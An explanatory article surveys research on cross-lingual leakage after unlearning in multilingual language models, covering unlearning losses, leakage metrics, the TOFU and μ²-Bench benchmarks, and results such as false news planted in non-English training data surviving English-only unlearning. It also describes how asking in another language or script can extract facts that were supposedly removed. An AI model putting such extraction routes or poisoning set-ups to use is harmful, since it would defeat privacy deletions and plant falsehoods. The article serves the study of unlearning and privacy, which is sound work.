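# Cross-lingual leakage after unlearning in multilingual language models

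## What does it mean to unlearn a fact in a multilingual model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it behaves as if it had never seen chosen data, without retraining it from scratch. Suppose an engineer teaches a model in English that Carmen Montenegro, an invented novelist, writes historical fiction. The engineer then uses English examples to make the model unlearn this fact, until it stops giving the right genre when asked in English. If a user then asks the same question in Hindi, the model may well answer it correctly.

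Researchers call it cross-lingual leakage when a fact unlearned in one language can still be retrieved in another. *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Choi, Min and Choo, 2024) reported an early case: unlearning with English text alone barely lowered a model's memory of the same sentences in other languages. A recent case comes close to the Montenegro example. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) used English examples to make Meta's Llama 3 unlearn facts about invented authors. The resulting model passed a standard statistical test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and even Hindi spelled with Latin letters, but narrowly failed in Hindi's own script (a p-value of 0.04 where the test requires more than 0.1). This failure means the model still differed detectably from one that never saw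 the facts, which is a weaker finding than a model reciting them on request.

### What counts as success

Demand for unlearning comes largely from privacy law and copyright. The European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA let people request deletion of their personal data, and Choi and colleagues interpret that right as covering data inside a trained model. Writers have also objected to models that reproduce their work.

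An unlearning request divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds the examples it should keep. For a multilingual model, Choi and colleagues assume parallel copies of both sets in each language, and they count unlearning as successful only if the model forgets the forget set and keeps the retain set in every language. This is the usual goal, but *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) also tests a setting in which the model should lose the fact in one language and keep it in the rest. A rights holder who controls only the French translation of a novel might want this.

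The ideal way to meet a deletion request is to retrain the model without the forget set. The new model cannot contain what it was never trained on, so the removal is certain to have worked. But training a large model is expensive, and most developers cannot repeat it for every request. Retraining is therefore used mainly as a standard for judging other methods. The model trained without the forget set is called the reference model (some papers call it the "oracle" or the "retain model"), and unlearning succeeds to the extent that the unlearned model behaves like it.

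A model never trained on text about Carmen Montenegro can still guess that she writes historical fiction, because it is a common genre. Unlearning should therefore lower the model's accuracy only to the reference model's rate of correct guesses, which is rarely zero. If the unlearned model gives the right answer less often than the reference model, unlearning has gone too far, and the model's avoidance of that answer could reveal to an observer that it once had the information.

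### TOFU and its invented authors

Montenegro comes from TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, a benchmark on which much of the multilingual research builds. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created it by having the language model GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each, or 4,000 pairs in all. Experimenters first fine-tune a trained model on these pairs, which means they continue its training on new text. They then try to make the model unlearn some of the authors. The benchmark offers forget sets of 1, 5 and 10 percent, or 2, 10 and 20 authors.

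When GPT-4 generated the fictitious authors without constraints, it gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". A model might guess such patterns without being trained on them. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and drew title words from a list of real books.

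When the facts are invented, the experimenter knows exactly where the model learned each one, which matters even more across languages than within one. A real novelist appears in the original training data in perhaps dozens of languages, and nobody can tell afterwards in which of them the model learned the novelist's genre. For an invented author like Montenegro, the experimenter chooses the language. Invented facts also make the reference model practical to train, since it takes only a second round of fine-tuning on the same starting model, with the forget authors left out.

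Testing with these facts is somewhat less realistic. The model learns them late and in a short burst, and Lizzo and Heck caution that a model may represent personal information from its original training differently. The multilingual versions also depend on translation. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) put TOFU into ten languages with Google's translation service and list translation quality among their possible limitations. For the version that Lizzo and Heck used, bilingual reviewers approved between 93 and 99 percent of a sample in each language, so bad translation probably explains little of the Hindi result above.

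### How the methods work

Most of the methods train the model further on the forget set for a few rounds, using a loss (the number that training reduces) designed for unlearning. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gathers the common losses in one software library. In the formulas below, $x$ is a question and $y$ its answer, $p_\theta$ is the model during unlearning, and $p_0$ is the model just before unlearning. The ordinary training loss is $\ell = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. $F$ and $R$ stand for averages over the forget set and the retain set.

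Gradient ascent turns ordinary training around and makes the right answer less likely:

$$L = -\,F[\ell]$$

This loss has no floor. Training can go on lowering the probability of the answer for ever, and it wrecks the rest of the model on the way. In a comparison by Lizzo and Heck, gradient ascent took Llama 3's score for general usefulness to zero. Gradient difference adds a counterweight, ordinary training on the retain set, with $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ setting the balance:

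$$L = -\gamma\,F[\ell] + \alpha\,R[\ell]$$

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, attacks the missing floor directly. It compares the answer's present probability with its probability before unlearning, $r = p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_0(y \mid x)$:

$$L = \frac{2}{\beta}\,F\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The method multiplies each example's gradient ascent update by the weight $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r$ is 1, so the weight is 1 and the update is the same as in gradient ascent. The weight shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely, and the constant $\beta$ controls how soon. SimNPO is a variant that drops the comparison with the old model. It uses the answer's probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and replaces $p_0$ with a fixed margin.

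Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model to prefer one response over another. For unlearning, the preferred response is a refusal such as "I don't know", and the dispreferred one is the true answer. With $s$ for the refusal's own ratio of new to old probability, the loss is, up to a constant factor:

$$L = -\,F\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log s - \beta \log r\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A model trained this way refuses cleanly instead of producing gibberish or false answers. However, a refusal is weak evidence that the fact was removed, since a model can learn to decline a question whose answer it still stores. Engineers usually add the retain term $\alpha R[\ell]$ to NPO, SimNPO and DPO as well.

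RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, leaves the answer's probability alone and scrambles the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass along. For text from the forget set, training pushes the activations $h_\theta$ at a chosen layer towards a random direction $u$, scaled by a constant $c$. For text from the retain set, it holds them near their old values $h_0$:

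$$L = F\left[\lVert h_\theta - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + R\left[\lVert h_\theta - h_0 \rVert^2\right]$$

None of these formulas contains a term for other languages. If the forget and retain sets are both in English, the Hindi sentence about Montenegro is not in the training data, and the model's handling of it changes only so far as it depends on weights that the English examples changed. Likewise, English retain examples don't directly protect knowledge in Hindi.

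### Four roles for a language

"Unlearning in English" is ambiguous because a language can enter such an experiment in four places. The learning language is the one in which the model was taught the fact. A source language is one whose examples the engineer uses to unlearn the fact. The question language is the one the user asks in, and the answer language is the one the user wants the reply in. These can differ, as when someone asks in Hindi and requests a reply in English. A route is a pairing of a question language with an answer language. A held-out language is one that the experimenter tests but does not use for unlearning.

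Studies differ in which language roles they vary, and this affects what their results mean. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) varies the learning, source and question languages independently across English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) also separates the question language from the answer language. Farashah and colleagues, by contrast, taught their model the facts in all ten languages. If that model still answers in Hindi after unlearning in English, it may be drawing on its Hindi training, which the unlearning did not target. If a model learned about Montenegro only in English, Hindi answers that are correct more often than guessing would produce must depend on something it learned in English.

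Script matters too, so some researchers count language-script pairs instead of languages. Skow and colleagues chose one fact to illustrate this, the genre of another TOFU author, Kalkidan Abera. They unlearned it using Hindi questions in Latin letters, with the answers in native script throughout. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when the same question was in Hindi's own script.

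### How facts spread between languages

A fact taught in English can leak in Hindi only if it has first spread to Hindi. Cross-lingual spread means that a model taught a fact in one language can answer questions about it in others. Multilingual models do this without special training, but only to a limited extent.

Skow and colleagues measured how far facts spread across 174 language-script pairs in three families of models. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 on average when the question and answer were both in the learning language. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when the answer was in that language too. In all three families, facts spread furthest from Spanish, ahead of English. Xiang and colleagues found a similar drop with Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model. They scored it from 0 to 100 on whether its answers matched the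 correct ones in meaning. After learning the facts in English, it scored 93 in English and between 10 and 15 in the other four languages.

A low score in Hindi after unlearning is weak evidence by itself that the fact was removed, since the model may have known little of it in Hindi to begin with. Researchers correct for this by measuring residual access, the share of the learned advantage that remains after unlearning.

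How well a model handles a language depends heavily on how much text it has seen in that language. Languages with plenty of text in the training data are called high-resource, and those with little are called low-resource, but studies draw the lines in different places. Farashah and colleagues put Hindi in the lowest of three resource classes for their ten languages, while Skow and colleagues put it in their top tier with 26 others, above 46 medium-resource and 101 low-resource entries. Choi and colleagues class Swahili as low-resource, while Skow and colleagues class it as medium. Anyone claiming that "low-resource languages leak more" therefore needs to say which languages they mean.

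### A common picture of the inside

A popular hypothesis is that facts may cross between languages because some of a language model's successive layers process meanings that the languages share. Xiang and colleagues summarize the hypothesis as three phases. The early layers turn words in Hindi or English into an internal form. The middle layers process the shared meanings, perhaps with a tilt towards English, which dominates the training data of many models. The late layers produce the output in the language of the answer. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) proposes a related division of the model's weights into one component that all languages share and a smaller remainder for each language.

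On this picture, how far unlearning reaches across languages depends on where in the model it acts. If training on English examples destroys the fact in the shared middle layers, the model loses it in Hindi too, which counts as erasure. If training only changes how the late layers produce English, the fact is suppressed. The model stops giving the answer in English but retains the information, and a Hindi question can elicit it. Testing only in English cannot distinguish the two cases.

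The spread figures are some evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. If a fact were stored in the middle layers in a form common to all languages, the model should produce it about as easily in Hindi as in English, provided the late layers handle Hindi well. But the measured gain falls from 0.82 in English to 0.09 in Hindi. Either the late layers are a serious bottleneck, or much of what the model learned was an English answer to a question about Montenegro, which a question in another language can also trigger.

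## How is leakage into other languages measured?

Experimenters measure leakage by asking the unlearned model about the forget set in several languages and scoring its answers. The model can still state a fact, but in different words, in the wrong language or with less confidence than before. Common scores treat these cases so differently that the same model can show almost no leakage on one score and look almost unchanged by unlearning on another.

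### Scores for a single answer

The simplest scores count shared words. Maini and colleagues used ROUGE-L recall, which takes the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the correct answer share in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the correct answer. This score can be high for a wrong answer and low for a right one. If the correct answer is "Danielle Johnson's favorite animal is the bear", the same sentence with "owl" in place of "bear" scores six out of seven, while "She loves bears most" scores zero.

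ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, can be much higher than the share of correct answers. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made Llama 2 unlearn facts about invented people. Its English answers got a ROUGE-L score of 0.87, but ChatGPT accepted only 43 percent of them as correct. The answers followed fixed templates, so a wrong answer still shared most of its words with the right one. In Chinese, the ROUGE-L score equalled the share of exact matches (both were 0.64), presumably because the software splits text at spaces and Chinese has none. The same ROUGE-L score can therefore mean different things in two languages.

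Length-normalised probability does without generated text. The experimenter feeds the model the question $x$ and the correct answer $y$, and reads off how likely the model finds each token given the ones before it. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens:

$$P = p(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

Measuring the probability that a model gives to an answer can reveal a fact that the model gives some probability but does not output. However, most tokens in an answer carry no information about the fact. In a hypothetical seven-token answer, the model might give six tokens a probability of 1 and the decisive token a probability of 0.1. The score is the geometric mean, $0.1^{1/7}$, or 0.72. If the same sentence takes 14 tokens in another language, and the decisive token again has a probability of 0.1 while the other 13 have a probability of 1, the score is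 0.85. Raw probabilities from two languages are therefore not comparable, and each covers only one wording of the answer.

TOFU's main test, called forget quality, depends less on the exact wording. For each question, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_5$ in the same format, and compute a truth ratio:

$$T = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} p(\hat y_j \mid x)^{1/|\hat y_j|}}{p(\tilde y \mid x)^{1/|\tilde y|}}$$

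A low truth ratio means the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than incorrect ones. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the reference model could come from the same distribution. A high p-value counts as a pass.

But a p-value does not measure the amount of leakage, and it depends heavily on the number of questions. With the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set, the two distributions must differ by about 30 percentage points somewhere before the test rejects at the 5 percent level, while with the 400 questions in the largest, 10 points are enough. A low p-value also does not show whether the model gives the right answer too often or too rarely. The p-value that Lizzo and Heck reported for Hindi does not show this by itself either.

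Xiang and colleagues instead score answers by meaning. They use a multilingual entailment classifier, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, to check whether the model's answer and the correct answer follow from each other. Native speakers reviewed 50 of the classifier's verdicts in each language. This is a better check than most studies include, but 50 verdicts give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If 45 were right, the classifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent.

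Other teams use a chat model to judge whether an answer contains the correct information. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first translates both answers into English, in case the judge is weak in languages such as Tamil or Albanian, but this adds the translator's errors to the judge's own. Skow and colleagues have their judge sort answers into full leakage, partial leakage, code-switching (mixing languages) and gibberish. The distinction between full and partial leakage matters a lot, since in one of their experiments Qwen3 disclosed 27 percent of the answers in full but 51 percent at least in part. A judge scores only the model's output, so it misses facts that the model retains but doesn't output.

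### Answers in the wrong language

Overlap scores fail more seriously when the model changes language. Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught two models facts about 40 invented people in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. The models were Qwen2, a multilingual Chinese model, and Llama 2, whose training data was mostly English. They then used only English examples to make each model unlearn some of the people. Qwen2's exact-match and ROUGE-L scores fell to zero in every language except Chinese.

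Qwen2 answered nearly every question in Chinese, so its scores collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set. The low forget-set scores looked like complete forgetting, but when ChatGPT compared the answers by meaning, it accepted 50 percent on the forget set and 92 percent on the retain set.

The team measures this language confusion with a score called N-Mix. A program cuts an answer into all its overlapping runs of $n$ words and identifies the language of each run. With $m_n$ for the share of runs in a language other than the question's, the score is

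$$\text{N-Mix} = 100 \cdot \frac{m_3 + m_4 + m_5 + m_6}{4}$$

Qwen2 scored 100 on English, German and Russian questions, 96 on Korean and 0 on Chinese, averaging 79. Llama 2 averaged 0.3.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that because English-only unlearning penalizes the English answer, the model can lower its loss by shifting probability to Chinese words with the same meaning. Llama 3.1's results fit this explanation well. It answered English questions in Spanish (an N-Mix of 99) but mostly used the right language for questions in other languages. The explanation fits Qwen2 less well, because its German, Korean and Russian answers also turned into Chinese, even though training never penalized them. The experiment was also small. In every language, the share of forget-set answers that ChatGPT accepted is a multiple of one fourteenth, as it would be if the forget set covered two people with seven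 questions each.

Sometimes only one word of the answer switches language after unlearning. *μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found such code-mixed answers in Google's Gemma3-12B. In one example, the model's most likely word after "fear of" was "wolves" before unlearning and the Spanish "lobos" afterwards. The switch lowers the probability of the correct English answer, so a probability score counts it as forgetting even though the model still gives the correct answer in Spanish. A mixed answer is not a leak if it is wrong, as when the model gave a teacher's job as "jardineira", which is Portuguese for gardener.

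### Residual access

Even a score that handles meaning correctly needs a baseline, because models guess. Residual access supplies one. Skow and colleagues compute it from the scores of the fine-tuned, reference and unlearned models on the same questions. The learned advantage is $p_{\text{finetuned}} - p_{\text{reference}}$. The part of it that survives is $p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{reference}}$. Residual access is the ratio of the two:

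$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{reference}}}{p_{\text{finetuned}} - p_{\text{reference}}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, the fine-tuned model scores 0.90 in English, the reference model 0.30 and the unlearned model 0.36. The corresponding Hindi scores are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.35. The unlearned model's raw scores are nearly the same in both languages, but $R$ is 0.06/0.60 = 0.1 in English and 0.15/0.30 = 0.5 in Hindi. Unlearning has removed nine tenths of the gain from fine-tuning in English but only half of it in Hindi.

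If the unlearned model scores below the reference model, $R$ is negative, which means unlearning has gone too far. An average over languages can hide leakage in one language because overshooting in another can cancel it out. Skow and colleagues found that gradient difference removed an average of 110 percent of access in other languages, but the worst language kept 26 percent. They therefore compare methods by both the maximum and the mean of $R$.

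$R$ also becomes unstable where the fact barely spread. If the fine-tuned model scores 0.22 and the reference model 0.20, a change of 0.01 in the unlearned model's score changes $R$ by 0.5. $R$ is a share, so it does not measure how much a user could learn. A model that keeps half of a large advantage over the reference model leaks more than one that keeps all of a tiny advantage.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

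How much unlearned material remains accessible in Hindi depends partly on when the engineer stops the unlearning run. Further steps tend to lower scores on that material in other languages too, but they also do more damage to the rest of the model. A method may therefore seem to leak badly because it was stopped early, or seem not to leak because it ran until the model produced gibberish.

To remove this effect, Skow and colleagues compare methods at the same amount of forgetting in the source languages. They save copies of the model at short intervals and measure progress in each source language as the share of the learned advantage that has disappeared, or $1 - R$. They keep the first copy whose progress averages at least 95 percent across the source languages and is at least 90 percent in each one. The second condition prevents thorough forgetting in English from making up for weak forgetting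 in, say, Swahili. The advantage that remains in the held-out languages then reflects how far unlearning spreads more than how long it ran. However, progress is calculated from a probability score, so two models with equal progress may still give users different answers.

### Scoring a fact across all its languages

Separate averages for each language don't show how many facts someone could still get by trying several languages. Suppose a model still answers half of the forget questions in German and half in Russian. If it answers the same half in both, someone who tries both languages gets only that half of the facts. If it answers one half in German and the other half in Russian, they get every fact in the forget set.

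The Knowledge Separability Score from *Knowledge Beyond Language* takes the fact as its unit. Hwang and colleagues first give each fact $i$ a forgetting score over the set of languages $L$:

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} s_{i,l}$$

Here $s_{i,l}$ is either the length-normalised probability of the answer in language $l$ or the judge's verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The separability score is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random fact from the forget set has a higher $S_i$ than a random fact from the retain set. A score of 0.5 means the two sets look alike, and 1 means they separate perfectly. In a test with Llama 3.1 and a 1 percent forget set, NPO scored 0.99 in the eight source languages but only 0.70 in the two held-out languages, Spanish and Afrikaans. No method scored above 0.76 on those two.

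A second version uses the precision-recall curve, which is stricter when the forget set is small. If retained facts outnumber forgotten ones by 99 to 1, damaging even a few percent of the retained facts produces more false alarms than there are forgotten facts. Pruning, which deletes selected parts of the network, scored 0.91 on the ROC version in the source languages and 0.12 on the precision-recall version. NPO scored 0.99 and 0.88.

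Neither version measures how much of a fact is gone. If every retained fact has a probability of 0.99 and every forget fact 0.80, the separation is perfect and the model still leaks. This happened in μ²-Bench, where NPO brought Gemma3-12B within 5 percent of the reference model's separability score in the source languages, but the judge still accepted 83 percent of its answers in those languages. Averaging over languages also hides leakage. A fact that survives in one of eight languages gets a forgetting score of 0.875, even though an attacker needs only one language to extract it.

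The Knowledge Persistence Score, from the same paper, comes closer to measuring this danger. It takes the facts that the model gets wrong in one language and computes the share that the model gets right in another, averaged over the other languages. With NPO and a 3 percent forget set, the share was 37 percent between source languages and 12 percent from a source language to a held-out one. The second figure is lower at least partly because the model knew fewer of the facts in Spanish and Afrikaans to begin with, and the score does not correct for that.

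### A case where the scores disagree

μ²-Bench reports several of these scores side by side. Hwang and colleagues invented 250 people with 20 attributes each, such as a hobby or a favourite animal, and wrote a question for every attribute in 12 languages, which makes 60,000 question-answer pairs. A model learns 200 of the people in four languages, then unlearns 1, 3 or 5 percent of them in the same four. The team tests it in these source languages and in four held-out languages that play no part in either stage, so correct answers there must come from cross-lingual spread or guessing. In setting 1, the source languages are English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, and the held-out ones are Spanish, Latvian, Chinese and Urdu. Setting 2 uses Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai as sources and holds out English, Latvian, Korean and Urdu.

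The other 50 people never appear in the training data. A privacy test measures how well an outsider could tell the forgotten people from these 50, relative to the reference model. A value of 0 matches the reference model, and a strongly negative value means an outsider could still tell the two groups apart using the model.

The reference model is trained on the retain set in all eight languages of a setting, while the tested model is trained in only four. This gives the reference model an advantage on retained facts in the held-out languages, so even a perfectly unlearned model might not match its separability score there.

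The scores disagree sharply for Gemma3-12B in setting 1, with a 1 percent forget set and LingTea, a multilingual unlearning method from Choi and colleagues:

| Score | Source languages, before and after | Held-out languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability (%) | 100.0 → 45.3 | 55.8 → 25.9 |
| Answers the judge accepted (%) | 100.0 → 91.9 | 76.9 → 73.1 |
| Privacy test (0 = reference model) | −107.9 → −1.1 | −86.9 → +9.2 |

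Measured by probability, unlearning removed more than half of the model's access in the held-out languages, and on the privacy test the result was close to the reference model. However, the judge accepted almost as many held-out answers as before, 117 of 160 (73.1 percent) compared with 123 (76.9 percent). The 160 answers come from 20 questions about each of the forget set's two profiles, asked in four languages.

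The contrast is clearer in terms of residual access, $R$. A model that guessed at random from the benchmark's lists of possible values (four seasons, 20 animals and so on) would get about 10 percent of the answers right. Using that rate as the reference model's score gives an $R$ of (73.1 − 10)/(76.9 − 10), or 0.94, on the judge's score. On probability, $R$ is at most 25.9/55.8, or 0.46, because any reference score above zero would make it smaller.

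Both figures can be right. If a model always outputs its most likely word, its answer stays "bear" when the probability of that word drops from 95 to 40 percent, as long as no other animal passes 40. The judge's figure can also be lower than the probability. Qwen2.5-7B in setting 2 ended up with about the same source-language probability as Gemma (43 percent), but the judge accepted only 14 percent of its answers. For a privacy request, the judge's figure seems more relevant because it describes what an ordinary user would read. Probability matters more against someone who can ask many times or inspect the model directly.

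With only two profiles, a change of six answers is weak evidence, and another pair of profiles might behave differently. Xiang and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random forget sets of two authors each and found that results varied widely for some language pairs. In a model that had learned the facts in English, unlearning them in Turkish lowered the English score by 16 ± 13 points.

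The case also shows how unequal forgetting can distort a comparison of methods. In μ²-Bench, Hwang and colleagues tuned each method to keep about 90 percent of the answer probability on the retain set, and let the amount of forgetting vary. Gradient ascent lowered Gemma's source-language probability only to 72 percent, so a worse held-out figure than LingTea's was to be expected (37 percent against 26). NPO lowered the source-language probability to 48 percent, close to LingTea's 45, and the two methods tied at 26 percent in the held-out languages.

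### Translation quality

All these comparisons assume that a question means the same thing in every language, and most benchmarks rely on machine translation to preserve the meaning. For μ²-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini translated the English pairs, Google's translation service translated them back, and both GPT-5.4-mini and human annotators compared the results with the originals. They found some errors, including a Chinese question that gave away its answer by asking for a man's "biggest fear of death".

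In another case, a German answer named a favourite toy as "Drachen", which can mean a kite or a dragon, and back-translation rendered it as "dragon". The German may have been fine, since kites are on the benchmark's list of toys. Back-translation can also miss a stilted sentence that happens to translate back into the original English. No native speakers reviewed the translations, which Hwang and colleagues list as a limitation.

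Translation errors can bias the results in either direction. A question that contains its answer makes leakage look worse, but residual access largely corrects for this because the hint also raises the reference model's score. A garbled question lowers every model's score, which leaves little learned advantage to measure, so real leakage in that language can go unnoticed.

The benchmarks from Hwang and colleagues keep people's names in Latin letters even in Chinese or Russian questions, so that the model can recognize the same person. A Russian user would probably write the name in Cyrillic. The Latin spelling may directly prompt the model to recall what it learned from English training data, in which case these benchmarks overstate how much leaks to users of other scripts.

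Xiang and colleagues say they chose close machine translations so that differences between languages cannot come from differences in content. Skow and colleagues added a test on 100 news documents with human translations in eight languages. Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, say that cross-lingual studies are hard to compare because they use different datasets and metrics. They plan a shared dataset of real facts and invented personal data with human-checked translations, starting with about 1,000 examples per language in languages including Czech, Slovak, Norwegian and Greek.

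## How much survives when a fact is unlearned in one language?

Published estimates of how much survives in other languages range from about 3 percent to nearly everything. Much of the difference comes from how the models learned the fact. If a model learned it in a single language and then unlearns it in that language, common methods remove most of what had spread to other languages, although a lot remains in some of them. If the model learned the fact from separate examples in several languages, unlearning it in one usually leaves most of it intact in the others.

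### Early results

The first evidence came in 2024, when Choi and colleagues made BLOOM, an open multilingual model, unlearn a set of English sentences. They measured memorization accuracy, the share of tokens in a text that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. Accuracy on translations of those sentences hardly changed.

This is weak evidence about facts, because BLOOM had probably not memorized the sentences, which came from the translation benchmark FLORES-200. Before unlearning, the 3-billion-parameter version correctly predicted 35.8 percent of the tokens in the English forget set and 36.6 percent in other English sentences from the benchmark. A model can reach such scores through grammar and context. If BLOOM never stored a sentence's content, unlearning the sentence in English could not have removed that content in French.

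### False news in nine languages

Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, avoided this problem by planting the information themselves. They took summaries of 100 real news stories and made a second version of each with a false detail added. One false detail was that some of the works in a New York exhibition of AI art contained subliminal messages. They used GPT-4o to expand each real summary into 100 articles and each false one into 20, for a total of 10,000 real and 2,000 false articles.

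A translation model then translated the false articles into German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian. The real articles stayed in English. The set-up simulates a developer filtering false text out of the English training data but missing it in other languages. Lu and Koehn trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B, each on the real articles plus the false ones in a single language (English or one of the eight others). They then trained each copy on English questions and answers about the real news. They trained a tenth copy on only the real news, as a reference model.

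They tested the models with 100 questions about the false details in all nine languages. GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained the false detail, and its verdicts on a sample did not differ significantly from those of human reviewers. Because the reference model gave almost no false answers, the percentage fall in false answers is close to the share of the learned advantage that unlearning removed.

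The false news spread unevenly across languages. Every model gave at least 60 false answers out of 100 when asked in the language of its false articles, and at least 20 when asked in English. When the articles were in one high-resource language and the questions in another, the count was often above 40. The Hausa model gave 82 false answers in Hausa and at most 11 in other languages, presumably not counting English.

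For unlearning, Lu and Koehn used gradient difference on newly written versions of the articles, so that a model could not succeed merely by losing the original wording. They stopped a run early if the model's answers about the real news became more than 20 percent worse. When the false news was in English, unlearning in English removed 94 percent of false answers across the question languages. The results were much less tidy for news planted in the other eight languages:

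| Unlearned in | Questions in English | Questions in the planted language | Questions in other high-resource languages | Questions in other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | smaller falls, some rises |
| The planted language | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |

A developer who unlearned and tested in English would have seen false answers drop by 90 percent and might have concluded that the unlearning had worked. But in the language where the false news was planted, false answers fell by only 55 percent. More training would not have helped much, since that fall came early in the run and further steps brought no improvement. Unlearning in the planted language nearly eliminated false answers there but increased them by 11 percent in English, so a model that had given 40 false answers in English would now give about 44.

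Lu and Koehn base their explanation of the pattern on the language of the models' replies. When asked about the false news in a high-resource language, the models mostly replied in English or in the language of the question. When asked in a low-resource language, they often replied partly in the language of the false articles. Lu and Koehn infer that the models answer high-resource questions from information that has spread between languages, and low-resource questions from a memory still tied to the original text. If so, unlearning in English would remove the information that has spread, while unlearning in the language of the false articles would remove the memory tied to the original text.

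General damage to the models, rather than forgetting, may explain part of the table. Lu and Koehn repeated the procedure on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 and tested it on school mathematics and science questions. Unlearning in the planted language cut accuracy from 92 to 67 percent in English, from 77 to 30 percent in Chinese and from 30 to 7 percent in Hausa. Unlearning in English did less harm, cutting accuracy from 92 to 85 percent in English and from 30 to 27 percent in Hausa. A model that has lost most of its ability in Hausa will also give fewer false answers in Hausa, so the 84 percent fall in low-resource languages probably overstates how much the forgetting spread to those languages. General damage does not explain why false answers in English increased.

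Unlearning in a closely related language was not a reliable substitute for unlearning in the language the news was planted in. For news planted in German, unlearning in Dutch removed 27 false answers to German questions, but for news planted in Urdu, unlearning in Hindi removed only 3. Lu and Koehn removed nearly all false answers by unlearning in English and the language of the planted news together.

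### The largest test

In September 2026, Skow and colleagues published a much larger test, with 174 language-script pairs and three small models: Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned each model on TOFU separately in 27 languages, which produced 81 fine-tuned models. They then applied SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU separately to each one to unlearn 10 percent of the authors in the language used for fine-tuning, which produced 243 unlearned models. Each fine-tuned model also has its own reference model in the same language.

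Every run stopped at a similar amount of forgetting in the learning language, so the methods differ mainly in their effects on other languages. The first three rows below give the average share of the learned advantage that unlearning removed, or $1 - R$. All values are percentages.

| Measure | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, with question and answer in the learning language | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.2 |
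| Removed, with only the question in another language | 91.0 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Removed, with question and answer in another language | 81.8 | 110.5 | 63.5 |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0 | 71.1 | 18.0 |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2 | 26.2 | 75.4 |

If a user changes only the language of the question, all three methods still work fairly well. Gaps in removal appear when the answer changes language too. In that case, RMU leaves more than a third of the advantage on average, and fewer than one language in five reaches 90 percent removal.

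Gradient difference removed more than 100 percent of the probability that fine-tuning had added, so its unlearned models ended up below their reference models. Suppose the reference model gives the answer a probability of 0.10, the fine-tuned model 0.30 and the unlearned model 0.08. Fine-tuning added 0.20 and unlearning removed 0.22, or 110 percent of the gain. This suggests that gradient difference lowers the probability of answers in other languages more or less indiscriminately. Even so, removal was below 90 percent in 29 percent of the other languages.

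The last row averages the results from each model's worst language, and the worst of a hundred noisy measurements will look bad partly by chance. Skow and colleagues limit this effect by excluding languages where the fine-tuned model gives the answer a probability below 0.10 or beats the reference model by less than 0.05. But residual access is still unstable when the advantage is as small as 0.05. The evidence that leaks exist is stronger than the evidence for their size. Skow and colleagues list the worst language for 70 unlearned models per method. All of the SimNPO and RMU models in this group kept some access in at least one other language, while 12 of the 70 gradient difference models kept none.

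The percentage removed also doesn't show how much there was to remove. As the spread figures showed, fine-tuning raised the probability of the right answer by 0.47 when only the question changed language, but by just 0.09 when the answer changed as well. SimNPO left about 9 percent of the first gain and 18 percent of the second, or roughly 0.04 and 0.02. These estimates are crude, because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages and because Skow and colleagues measured the gains against the model before fine-tuning instead of the reference model. Still, they suggest that more of the fact remains accessible when only the question changes language, even though unlearning removes a larger percentage in that case, so someone asking in Hindi would be more likely to get the right answer in English than in Hindi.

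The average of 0.09 covers many languages that these models can barely write. In the languages that received the most, the probability rose by 0.2 to 0.3. If RMU left three quarters of that gain, the model would still favour the right answer by 0.15 or more.

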